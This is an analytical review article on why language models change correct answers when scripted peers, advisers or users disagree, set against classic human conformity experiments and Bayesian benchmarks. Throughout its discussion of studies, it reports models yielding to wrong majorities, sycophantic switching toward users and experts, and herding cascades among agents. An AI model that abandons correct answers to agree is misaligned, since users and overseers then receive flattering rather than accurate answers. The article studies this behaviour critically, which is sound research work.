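# Normative and informational social influence in language models: what models respond to when peers disagree

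## Two reasons for agreeing with a group

People often change an answer when they hear that others gave a different one. Social psychologists distinguish two reasons for this. In informational influence, a person takes what the others say as evidence about what is true. In normative influence, a person goes along to be accepted or to avoid conflict. "Normative" here refers to the norms of a group, not to what is rational. Conformity covers any change of answer toward the one that others gave, whatever the reason.

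Psychologists drew the distinction between normative and informational influence in the 1950s to describe people. It now matters for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because developers often run several together as agents that read one another's answers before settling on their own. A peer is an agent, real or scripted, whose answer a model sees in this way. Models sometimes give up a correct answer for a wrong one that their peers share, and the cause matters for preventing this. Better information about the peers' reliability might help if the model overrates them as a source, but it may do little if the model is responding to the prospect of disagreeing in front of them. In that case, hiding the model's answer from its peers may do more.

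### Asch's line judgments

Most of the experiments on models derive from one in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) that looked like a test of eyesight. Asch put a student in a classroom with seven to nine others who were working for him, showed them all a vertical line, and had each say aloud which of three other lines matched its length. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all chose the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student sat next to last and so heard all but one of the others before answering.

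The 123 subjects, all male college students, gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time on those 12 rounds, compared with 0.7% for 37 students who judged the same lines alone. About a quarter of the subjects never followed the majority, and slightly more than a quarter followed it on eight or more rounds. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, later repetitions found some decline in conformity in North America after the 1950s, but still a good deal of it.

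Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had reasoned that so many people were unlikely to be wrong. Others still saw the lines correctly but yielded because they found openly opposing the group unbearable. A few did not seem to know that they had yielded. Sometimes one person gave several reasons. A student who went along on some rounds asked "Who am I to disagree with everybody?", said that a majority is usually right, and added that after disagreeing for so long one might as well agree.

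In a variation with 14 subjects, Asch let the real subject write the answers down while the others still answered aloud. Errors fell to 12.5%. The subject had the same evidence as before, since the others gave the same wrong answers, but no longer had to contradict the group out loud. The comparison is only suggestive, because Asch had too few subjects to establish the difference statistically. The written answers were also not fully private, since all but one of the subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers.

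### Deutsch and Gerard's two definitions

Deutsch and Gerard named the two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They defined normative influence as "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", where the other may be a person, a group or oneself. They defined informational influence as "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". They thought the two usually occur together, but that either can occur alone. For example, a person can voice a belief they do not hold, or learn from an opponent they have no wish to please.

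To separate the two reasons, Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with 101 students at New York University, using three false peers instead of Asch's larger majority. Each subject made 36 judgments, half with the lines in view and half from memory, and the peers were wrong on 24 of the 36. In the face-to-face condition, everyone sat together and answered aloud. In the anonymous condition, partitions separated the subjects, who answered by pressing a button and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. The third condition used the same setup, but the experimenters told subjects that they formed a group competing with nineteen others, and that every member of the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets.

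Some subjects in the first two conditions also committed to an answer before they saw anyone else's. They wrote it on an erasable pad, on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect, or on a signed sheet that went to the experimenter. The table gives the average number of errors in the peers' direction, out of a possible 24.

| Subject's own answer beforehand | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
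| Not written down | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Not written down, group reward | not run | 12.47 |
| Erasable pad | not run | 3.90 |
| Unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Signed sheet, handed in | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Anonymity lowered the number of errors by only about one. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the small effect partly to their own procedure, because many subjects had not understood that nobody could identify their answers. The group reward had a far larger effect, more than doubling the errors even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the 15 subjects in that condition mentioned, unprompted, feeling obligated to the others, and nobody in the comparison condition did.

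Deutsch and Gerard read this as normative influence because they assume the peers were equally believable in both conditions, since they were strangers and could see the lines equally well. That assumption is open to doubt, because a subject might suppose that people with theatre tickets at stake look more carefully, which would make their answers better evidence. The reports of obligation favour the normative reading but don't rule out this explanation.

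Subjects in the anonymous condition still made errors, although people judging alone make almost none, so the group influenced them even when nobody could show disapproval. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the subjects were treating the others' judgments as a more or less trustworthy source of information. They also thought the effect of writing an answer down showed that social pressure can protect a correct judgment, since people feel bound by what they have put on record.

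### Public compliance and private acceptance

Psychologists cannot observe a motive directly, so they infer it from its effects. Herbert Kelman's *Processes of Opinion Change* (1961) distinguishes the effects of influence, which are public conformity and private acceptance, from the motives behind it, which are normative and informational. Public conformity means stating the group's answer while privately holding a different one. Private acceptance means giving the group's answer even when no one else can see the response.

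In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls the study that led him to this line of work. Seventh-graders heard a message about comic books that went against their own views, then wrote essays giving their opinion. Kelman pressed some of them to support the speaker and promised an attractive reward for doing so, while the others had more freedom. The children under pressure agreed with the speaker most in their essays, but separate questionnaires showed that the attitudes of the freer children had moved further.

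A 1958 experiment tied the gap to surveillance. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation, then filled in three questionnaires under different conditions. One speaker seemed to control resources the students needed, another was someone they would like to be associated with, a third was credible, and the fourth, a control, had none of these advantages. Students who heard the speaker with resources shifted their opinions only on the questionnaire that the speaker would supposedly see, while the shift among those who heard the credible speaker did not depend on surveillance.

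A gap between public and private answers is the usual sign of normative influence, because a person who wanted the group's approval gains nothing by repeating its answer in private. A person who took the answer as evidence has no reason to drop it once the group stops watching, so informational influence tends to end in private acceptance, as another textbook chapter, *Influencing and Conforming*, explains.

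The sign is less reliable in the other direction, because a belief that survives in private may still owe something to a wish to belong. Kelman came to think that two categories were too few, partly because of accounts of religious conversion and of "thought reform" in Chinese prisons. Converts in these accounts really believed what they said, but their belief continued to depend on their tie to the people who had instilled it. Kelman called this identification, and added it to compliance and internalization, in which a person adopts a view because it fits their own values.

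### What changes when the subject is a language model

Deutsch and Gerard's definition of normative influence cannot apply to language models without changes. It relies on "positive expectations", which they explained as expectations that lead to positive feelings when fulfilled and to alienation when not. Nobody has established that a language model has such feelings, or a need for approval that disagreement could leave unmet.

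A workable definition has to refer to behaviour. Influence on a model counts as normative when the model moves toward its peers' answer in response to social cues that carry no evidence about the answer. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question one way, then switches to its peers' answer when the prompt adds that the peers will read its reply. If the rest of the prompt is the same, the switch is a response to the audience, because the added sentence gives no evidence about the chemistry. The definition applies whatever causes the response. The model could have learned it from human conversations in the training text, or it could be a side effect of training on human ratings, which is a common explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users.

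Some cues are harder to classify as normative or informational. Telling a model that its peers belong to its own team appeals to loyalty, but may also suggest that they are competent. Experiments on publicity, evaluation and group membership have to deal with this problem case by case.

The older experiments also involved physical presence, which models do not have. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that when a person defers to a measuring or computing machine, the influence can hardly be normative except in a very indirect sense. Language models reverse the roles, since the machine is now the one deferring, often to other machines. Asch had proposed telling subjects how an absent group judged the lines and comparing the effect with that of a group in the room. A model that reads a list of other agents' answers is in roughly the same position as a subject told about the absent group.

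### The two-answer test

In the standard test for conformity in models, the experimenter first asks the model a question without showing it any peers' answers. The experimenter then repeats the question along with the peers' answers, which are usually scripted and usually identical, and compares the model's two answers. A change from correct to wrong is called a harmful revision, and a change from wrong to correct is called a beneficial revision.

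Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a test very close to Asch's in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024). They tested four small models of seven to nine billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-v0.3-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B). For factual questions, they kept only those that a model had answered correctly by itself. They then wrote a dialogue in which one to nine participants gave the same wrong answer before the model's turn. All the models conformed to some degree. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, gave the planted answer more often as the number of participants grew, on both factual and opinion questions.

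In a control condition where each participant gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, adding participants made little difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy. The participants' agreement on one wrong answer therefore misled the model, not the dialogue format.

The second well-known use of the test is BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions that Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, ran on eleven models. Its five protocols differ in what the peers do:

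- In Raw, the model answers alone.
- In Correct Guidance, six peers give the right answer first.
- In Wrong Guidance, six peers give the same wrong answer first.
- In Trust, the peers are right in several earlier rounds and wrong in the last.
- In Doubt, the peers are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last.

For the last three protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions a model got right in Raw that it then got wrong. Under Wrong Guidance, the rate averaged 23.5% across the largest model in each of five series, ranging from 10.0% for Llama3.1-405B to 39.7% for Gemma2-27B. It was 24.4% for GPT-4o and 95.3% for the much smaller Qwen2-7B. Under Trust, the five large models averaged 31.3%. Four of them had higher rates than under Wrong Guidance, while Gemma2-27B's rate fell.

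The highest average, 47.2%, is for the Doubt protocol, in which the peers are right in the final round. A model that errs there has rejected a correct majority rather than yielded to a wrong one. Weng and colleagues describe Trust and Doubt as relationships that form between agents, but a track record is also evidence. It gives someone a reason to believe peers who have been right several times in a row and to avoid the answers of peers who have always been wrong.

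Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so these rates describe only older models, but the problem of interpretation remains. A changed answer alone does not show why a model changed it, and most of the further findings fit more than one explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more on questions where their initial confidence was low. That looks like sensible use of evidence, but Deutsch and Gerard had predicted that uncertainty would make people more open to both normative and informational influence. Zhu and colleagues also found that adding one participant with a different wrong answer reduced conformity, most clearly in the models that had conformed most. A dissenter makes the majority less convincing as evidence, and in a human group also makes it less awkward to disagree.

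The effects of training are also hard to interpret. Instruction-tuned models conformed less than their base models. This seems to conflict with the idea that training on human preferences teaches models to please everyone in the conversation, but the tuned models might only have been better at the task. Zhu and colleagues left open whether models conform out of something like a desire for accuracy and acceptance, or because they are uncertain.

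Both studies also differed from the human experiments in that the first answer came from a separate prompt, so the model did not see it when it answered again alongside its peers. The model was like Deutsch and Gerard's subjects who had written nothing down, the group that made the most errors.

### Four signals in one prompt

When several peers give the same answer, a model could be responding to any of four things:

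- The repeated answer text. If six peers choose B, the letter B appears six more times in the prompt. A model trained to continue text might favour it for that reason alone, regardless of who chose it.
- The number and identity of the peers. They may be many or few, and the prompt may present them as people, experts, strangers or other copies of the same model.
- The peers' reasons. A peer may offer a bare stance, meaning an answer without reasons, or an argument that supports the answer well or badly.
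- The social consequences of disagreeing. Others may see the model's answer, score it, or treat a dissenter differently.

A result from Zhu and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the first two. They replaced the list of individual answers with a single sentence from an organiser saying that all previous participants had chosen B. Conformity fell substantially, although the majority was as large and as unanimous as before. This suggests that repetition causes some of the conformity. But the change also turned several first-hand statements into one second-hand report, which a careful reader might give less weight.

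A majority can exert informational as well as normative influence, because the number of people who agree can itself be evidence. Deutsch and Gerard allowed that three uncertain judges who agree may be more reliable than one, and the student who told Asch that a majority is usually right was drawing a crude inference. One can calculate the strength of this evidence from how accurate the majority's members are and how independently they err. Reasons can also have an effect without persuading. A long, confident explanation repeats the peer's answer and suggests that the peer will not back down, and either might change a model's answer even if the argument has no effect. To learn which signal a model follows, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed, for instance by keeping six peers and their answer the same while replacing good reasons with bad ones.

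## When following the majority is good reasoning

A model that drops a correct answer because six peers gave a different one has not necessarily reasoned badly. Someone who is fairly sure of an answer should usually change their mind after learning that six competent people independently reached another. Probability theory specifies how much their confidence should shift, and models can be held to the same standard. If a model shifts more than this, something other than good use of evidence must be at work, and normative influence is one of several possible explanations.

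### Adding up independent answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a peer who is right with probability q chooses A. The peer would choose A with probability q if A were correct and 1 − q if B were correct. By Bayes' theorem, the peer's choice therefore multiplies the odds that A is correct by the ratio of these probabilities, q/(1 − q). If the peer is right two-thirds of the time, its choice doubles the odds.

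If another peer's errors are independent of the first one's, its answer multiplies the odds again. Adding is easier than multiplying, so researchers work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one option divided by the probability of the other. On this scale, every peer who chooses A adds ln(q/(1 − q)) and every peer who chooses B subtracts it:

log-odds of A = log-odds of A before hearing the peers + (peers for A − peers for B) × ln(q/(1 − q))

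When all peers are equally accurate, only the margin of the vote matters, so a vote of six to four is as much evidence as a vote of two to nil. The model's own confidence sets the starting odds. Suppose a model is 90% sure of B, which is odds of 9 to 1, and six peers who are each right only 60% of the time all choose A. Each peer multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, so together they multiply them by about 11.4. This outweighs the 9 to 1, so the model should switch to A with about 56% confidence. With five such peers, it should keep B.

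A peer that is right half the time adds ln 1, which is zero, so its answer is not evidence either way. If a peer is usually wrong, as the peers in Weng and colleagues' Doubt protocol seemed to be, its choice of an answer is evidence against that answer.

Agreement can be stronger evidence when there are more than two options. Suppose a peer is right 60% of the time on questions with four options and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong ones. It picks each wrong option about 13% of the time, so its answer multiplies the odds of the option it chose over any other by 4.5, compared with 1.5 for a peer with the same accuracy on questions with two options.

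None of this can be calculated for a test that doesn't specify q. Zhu and colleagues didn't state how accurate their scripted participants were, so we can't tell from their conformity rates whether the models yielded too much. A harmful revision may still have been the right decision if the model had good reason to trust its peers.

### When peers share their errors

The calculation assumes that the peers' errors are independent, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one peer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose that six peers, each right 70% of the time, all choose A, and that there is a 30% chance that they copied a single source. If A is correct, all six choose it with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7⁶, or 0.292. If B is correct, they all choose A with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3⁶, or 0.091. The ratio is 3.2, which justifies 76% confidence in A for someone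 with no prior view. The possibility of a common source therefore lowers the justified confidence from 99.4%, the figure for six peers who certainly worked separately, to only slightly more than the 70% that a single peer would justify.

Language models share errors. On a benchmark of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Agreement between models therefore loses most of the extra weight it would have as evidence if errors were spread over several options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among individually accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models may therefore provide less independent evidence.

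Researchers who use panels of models to grade other models' outputs have tried to measure how many independent votes a panel loses when its members' errors are correlated. A common formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of n members is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.36 across 21 judge configurations, which leaves about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which leaves 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated 2.0 to 2.5 for nine judges from seven model families. Adding more judges of the same kind helps little, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 2.8 votes at SynthAVE's correlation.

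The formula corrects the variance of the average vote, so it is only a rough guide to how much evidence a unanimous vote provides. In the six-peer example, ρ is 0.3 and the formula gives 2.4 votes. Counting the peers as 2.4 independent votes would give a confidence of 88%, but the correct figure is 76%.

### Information cascades

Answers also stop being independent when people hear one another before deciding. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) give the example of three people who choose in turn whether to adopt something. Each has one private signal about whether adopting is a good idea, and all the signals are equally reliable. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

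Ann goes first and follows her signal, so everyone can infer it from her choice. Suppose she adopts. If Bob's signal is also favourable, he adopts too. If it is unfavourable, it exactly offsets Ann's, and he tosses a coin. Carol, seeing two adoptions, knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was. That outweighs a single unfavourable signal, so she adopts whatever her own signal is. She is in an information cascade, where a person's best choice does not depend on their private information. Her choice reveals nothing about her signal, so the next person faces the same decision and also adopts, and a hundred people may adopt in this way based on only the first two signals.

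If each signal is right with probability p, the cascade ends on the correct choice with probability p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). For signals that are right two times in three, this is 71%, barely better than the 67% each person would achieve alone. If people could see each other's signals instead of only each other's choices, later people would almost always choose correctly. Cascades are also fragile, since one new public signal can break them even if it is no more accurate than a private one. Everyone in this example wants only to be right, so a large group's agreement on a wrong answer is not in itself evidence of social pressure.

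Anyone who speaks late in a sequence therefore has to discount the opinions they have heard. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes* gives the example of an engineer who votes fifth in a meeting and has to work out how far the first speaker swayed the second, how far those two swayed the third, and so on.

People often follow a majority when the evidence favours it, but they tend to give their own evidence too much weight. In *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016) gave 40 students written scenarios in which earlier players had each drawn a ball from one of two urns and announced which urn they thought it was. When the student's own ball suggested one urn and two or three earlier players had all chosen the other, Bayes' theorem favours following them, and the students did so about 75% of the time. When the evidence was evenly balanced,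 they went with their own ball in 80% of cases. On a scale where 1 is correct, they gave a weight of 0.78 to the other players' choices and 1.22 to their own draws.

Results for language models conflict. Hansen and Lee (2025) gave models a trading experiment originally run on finance professionals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their private signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans, and that cascades made up 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20% of the humans'. Models explicitly instructed to maximise profit joined more of the profitable cascades, but also more of the unprofitable ones. *Steering the Herd* (2025) also found that models need a stronger public belief than ideal reasoners do before they enter a cascade, because they overreact to private signals that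 contradict what they already believe.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found far more herding among language models than among humans. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each in populations of several hundred agents or more. Each agent looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some populations saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and others did not. On a standard measure of divergence between the two groups, the average shift in recommendations was about nine times as large as in a well-known experiment with human listeners, and about four times as large when the titles also appeared in order of popularity. Models without step-by-step reasoning diverged two to three times as far as reasoning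 models, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when the songs were ranked.

The comparison with humans is loose, because the people had listened to songs and downloaded them. The conflict with the trading experiment may arise because a trader in Hansen and Lee's setting holds a private signal, while an agent looking at 48 unfamiliar titles knows almost nothing, so the count may be the best evidence it has. But Hashemi and colleagues' songs have no correct ranking, and the reliability of the counts isn't stated, so nobody can calculate how much the counts should have changed the agents' choices. Nothing in the experiment rewarded conformity.

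### Private evidence against advisers

In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong and colleagues (2025) come closer to a real test because they stated the reliability of every piece of information. They adapted Schöbel and colleagues' method to nine models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

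Each model played a professional who had to choose between two equally likely options. In the medical task, it was a clinician deciding between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the lower bowel. It received one private signal, such as vomiting, which pointed to appendicitis with 66.7% probability. It also saw the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, each right 66.7% of the time. In the legal task, a defence lawyer predicted acquittal or conviction, and the private signal and the advisers were all 55% accurate. In the investment task, an analyst classified a startup, and the signal and advisers were all 70% accurate. The prompt labelled each adviser as a human or an AI. The models reasoned step by step, then gave a choice and a confidence level. They completed each task's 52 trials three times.

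When the evidence favoured one option, the models chose it at least 85% of the time on average, and almost always when the evidence was strong. Their confidence also rose with the evidence, from 0.66 to 0.86 in the medical task as the correct probability rose from 0.67 to 0.89. Zhong and colleagues conclude that informational influence is the main driver of conformity. This is plausible, but the result supports it only weakly, because much of the added evidence came from more advisers agreeing, and a model that responded to the pressure of a larger majority would also have followed them more.

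A more informative analysis uses a regression to estimate the weight the models gave each type of signal. It predicts the models' log-odds by multiplying each signal's correct log-odds by a fitted weight and adding the results. A weight of 1 means that the models used the signal as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Human and AI advisers received nearly the same weight in every task, so the table combines them. The table also lists each weight multiplied by the signal's correct log-odds, which is how far one signal moved the models' log-odds.

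| Task | Stated accuracy | Correct log-odds | Private weight | Private effect | Adviser weight | Adviser effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| Medical | 0.667 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Investment | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The legal task is the only one in which the models gave any signal too much weight. If the private signal in a legal case points to acquittal and a single adviser predicts conviction, the correct confidence in acquittal is 50%, because both are right 55% of the time. For the models, the private signal adds 0.16 and the adviser subtracts 0.31. The total of −0.15 corresponds to a confidence of 0.46, the average the models reported in balanced legal trials. The same calculation gives 0.48 for the medical task, which matches the reported figure, and 0.53 for the investment task, where the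 models reported 0.50.

The difference between weights of 1.55 and 0.81 comes to only four percentage points of confidence, because a 55% signal is weak. Small differences in confidence can still change a choice. In balanced legal trials, the models chose the option their private signal favoured only 40% of the time, compared with 54% in the medical task and 61% in the investment task.

### Is the extra weight social?

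Zhong and colleagues call the legal result "normative-like". On their account, models weigh evidence cautiously when it is fairly reliable and follow the majority when it is not. Zhong and colleagues suggest two possible explanations without choosing between them. The models could be imitating groupthink in their training text, or training on human feedback could have taught them to give agreeable answers.

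A weight above 1 shows that the models relied too heavily on the advisers, but not why. The experiment cannot measure the effect of approval, because the prompts never varied who would see the answer or what would happen to a dissenter. The advisers' identity did vary, but it made no difference.

The comparison between tasks also confounds reliability with subject matter, because all the 55% signals were about trials and all the 70% signals were about startups. The models may respond to lawyers, or to a lack of direct evidence against a defendant, in ways that have nothing to do with uncertainty. Running every task at all three levels of reliability would have separated the effects of reliability and subject matter.

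The adviser effects in the table also suggest that the models may simply respond too little to an adviser's stated accuracy. Between the legal and the investment task, the log-odds that one adviser should contribute rise more than fourfold, from 0.20 to 0.85, while the actual effect only about doubles, from 0.31 to 0.60. In terms of accuracy, the models treated advisers who were right 55%, 67% and 70% of the time as if they were right about 58%, 61% and 65% of the time. Such underreaction would lead models to overrate weak advisers and underrate strong ones, whether or not social approval influences them.

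Like the models with their advisers, people give too much weight to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, even when the evidence is not social. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people single signals of 16 different strengths. The subjects gave too much weight to signals that were less than 60% reliable and too little to those above about 67%, with the switch at an estimated 64%. Augenblick and colleagues explain this by an imprecise sense of how strong a signal is, which pulls every estimate toward the middle. Their fitted curve implies a weight of about 1.3 for a 55% signal and 0.9 for a 70% signal.

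This explanation is incomplete, however. If the models were just insensitive to the stated accuracy, they should also have overweighted their private signals in the legal task, since those were also 55% reliable. Instead they gave them a weight of 0.81. The models treated an adviser and a private clue of equal reliability differently, mainly in the legal task. They may have overestimated the legal expert's reliability despite the stated 55%, which would be a mistake about evidence and therefore informational influence. The data are also consistent with a pull toward the group.

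Zhong and colleagues also describe the pattern as universal across the nine models, because the term in their regression for differences between models was zero. But that term only measures whether a model leans toward one of the two options regardless of the evidence, so the models could all have a value of zero and still weigh advisers quite differently.

Schöbel and colleagues' other experiment is a better test. They put 40 students in the role of an assistant physician and told them that every earlier diagnosis was right two times in three, whether it came from a fellow assistant or from the medical director. The students gave the director's diagnoses a weight of 1.12 and their fellow assistants' a weight of 0.85. The stated accuracy was the same and only the rank differed, so the gap of 0.27 may reflect normative influence. However, students might have suspected that the director was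 more accurate than the instructions said.

### How sure the model was to begin with

The correct response to peers depends on both the model's confidence and theirs. When there are two options and a single adviser disagrees, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and recorded the probability each model gave each answer. They then told the model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. The main results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from 2025. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance, so its advice should not have affected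 Gemma's answer. But when the prompt hid Gemma's earlier answer and this adviser disagreed with it, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below 77%. The threshold rose to 92% with a 60% accurate adviser and 96% with a 70% accurate one.

Overall, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as an ideal reasoner would when the adviser disagreed, but only 1.1 times as much when the adviser agreed. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B also overweighted disagreement. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues varied the stated accuracy within one task, so subject matter cannot explain the result. A poor grasp of percentages cannot fully explain it either, because that should distort agreement as much as disagreement. The models may have learned that an initial answer is usually wrong when someone suggests a different one. If so, they would still be inferring what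 is true, though poorly in this setting.

Opposing advice changed Gemma's choice 85% of the time when the prompt hid its earlier answer, but only 39% of the time when the prompt showed it. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects also resisted social influence better after writing down an answer.

If uncertainty makes models yield, some of what researchers call sycophancy may be uncertainty. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MUSE, a test designed to separate the two. MUSE simulates pushback from a user rather than from peers, but the same question applies to peer disagreement. The paper tests the proprietary model GPT-5.4 and six open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Granite 4.1 30B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B) on questions about medicine, economics and business.

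To measure a model's uncertainty, Guo and colleagues had it answer each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and calculated the entropy of its answers. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, where p is each option's share of the samples. It is zero when all the answers are identical and one bit when they split evenly between two options. In the test, the model chose from four options, one of them correct. It then had to choose between its first answer and a fifth option, which was always wrong. The table gives the share of questions on which it switched.

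| Questions | GPT-5.4, zero entropy | GPT-5.4, above zero | All seven models, zero entropy | All seven models, above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

On average, models switched more often when they had been uncertain, but the size of the difference varied widely. Llama 3.3 70B's switch rate on economics questions rose from 7% to 77% under uncertainty, while Olmo 3.1 32B's rate on business questions did not increase. Guo and colleagues call the switches at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and liken them to normative influence. They liken the additional switching under uncertainty to informational influence.

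The part of this argument about uncertainty is reasonable, although Deutsch and Gerard expected doubt to make people more open to both normative and informational influence. The other part assumes that zero entropy means the model had no doubt, which isn't necessarily true. Even after fifty identical answers, the chance that the next one will differ could still be around 6%. More importantly, repeated sampling measures consistency, and a model can be consistent without having good grounds for confidence. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma 3 12B's raw scores by 3.3 before its confidence matched its accuracy. If a model needed a correction of that size, then on a two-option question where it should be 80% confident, it would give the same answer 99% of the time in uncorrected sampling. It would give fifty identical answers on about 60% of such questions, and a hundred on about 36%.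 GPT-5.4 may be better calibrated than a small Gemma model, but this can't be determined from the entropy figures alone.

The design also gives a model a good reason to switch, because the new option was not among the four it first chose from and may look better. Each question originally had ten options, nine of them wrong. If a model's favourite of the ten is a wrong one, there is a one-in-nine chance that it is the option held back, and a model that then switches to it is only giving the answer it preferred from the start. When Guo and colleagues deliberately held back the wrong answer that the model had chosen most often, switching increased, including at zero entropy.

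It is also unclear whom the model would have been pleasing by switching. In the main test, the follow-up message asked it to consider an alternative option and then make a final decision, but nobody claimed that the alternative was correct. Some of the switches may therefore be reconsideration changes, which happen when a model merely has to answer again.

Guo and colleagues compared this neutral wording with two others on the same questions. In one, the user believed the new option was correct, and in the other, an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it. Models generally switched least often with the neutral wording, more often with the user's opinion, and most often with the experts' suggestion. On the economics questions, the expert wording raised the switching rate at zero entropy for Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, so these two models were responding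 to more than the option itself. For GPT-5.4, it only changed how steeply switching rose with uncertainty. But senior economists are more likely than an anonymous user to be right about economics, so a model that weighed the evidence well would also defer to them more.

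## Repeated answers and the number of peers

Models sometimes switch to an answer that nobody has endorsed, as some did under Guo and colleagues' neutral wording. This is a problem for the standard conformity test, because a switch to the peers' answer could be a response to the peers or just to the repeated text. One way to distinguish the two is to repeat the same text without any peers.

### The no-source condition

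Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, did this with six open-weight models: Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from seven datasets that test science, professional knowledge, common misconceptions and reasoning.

Each model answered every question twice. The first time it saw only the question, and Hu and Qu recorded the probability it gave to each option letter, counting the most probable one as its answer. The second time, the prompt also contained the model's first answer and six lines that all asserted the same option. In the main test, this was the wrong option that the model had rated highest. Apart from small changes in wording, only the source of the six lines varied:

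- With no source, the line "The answer is B" appeared six times, introduced only as text that "appeared before your final answer".
- Numbered people gave the answer in the form "Person 1: The answer is B".
- Named peers were more conversational, as in "Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is B".
- Experts gave it as members of "a panel of expert professors".

Two baselines contained no stated answer. One was a request to double-check, and the other added six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully. The table gives harmful revisions for prompts whose six lines contained a wrong answer, and beneficial revisions for those whose six lines contained the right one.

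| Added before the second answer | Harmful revisions | Beneficial revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| No source | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Experts | 79.4% | 78.4% |

The models gave up two-thirds of their correct answers when the repeated answers in the prompt had no source. Attributing the repeated answers to ordinary people did not increase this share on average, nor did labelling the speakers as students or online participants. Attributing them to an expert panel increased it by 12.9 percentage points, and the share was higher than with no source in all six models. Most of this increase came from the sentence introducing the panel. On questions where the model had been less than 90% confident, the tag "Expert" added 1.9 points by itself, and the introduction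 added another 8.8.

Results varied widely between models. When the answers had no source, the rate of harmful revisions ranged from 42.0% for Gemma-2-9B to 91.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Attributing the answers to numbered people raised the rate by 6.5 points for Gemma and 9.2 points for Llama, but lowered it for Mistral and all three Qwen models. The lower average for numbered people is therefore largely due to the Qwen family. Across Gemma, Llama and Mistral, attribution to numbered people raised the rate by about two points on average.

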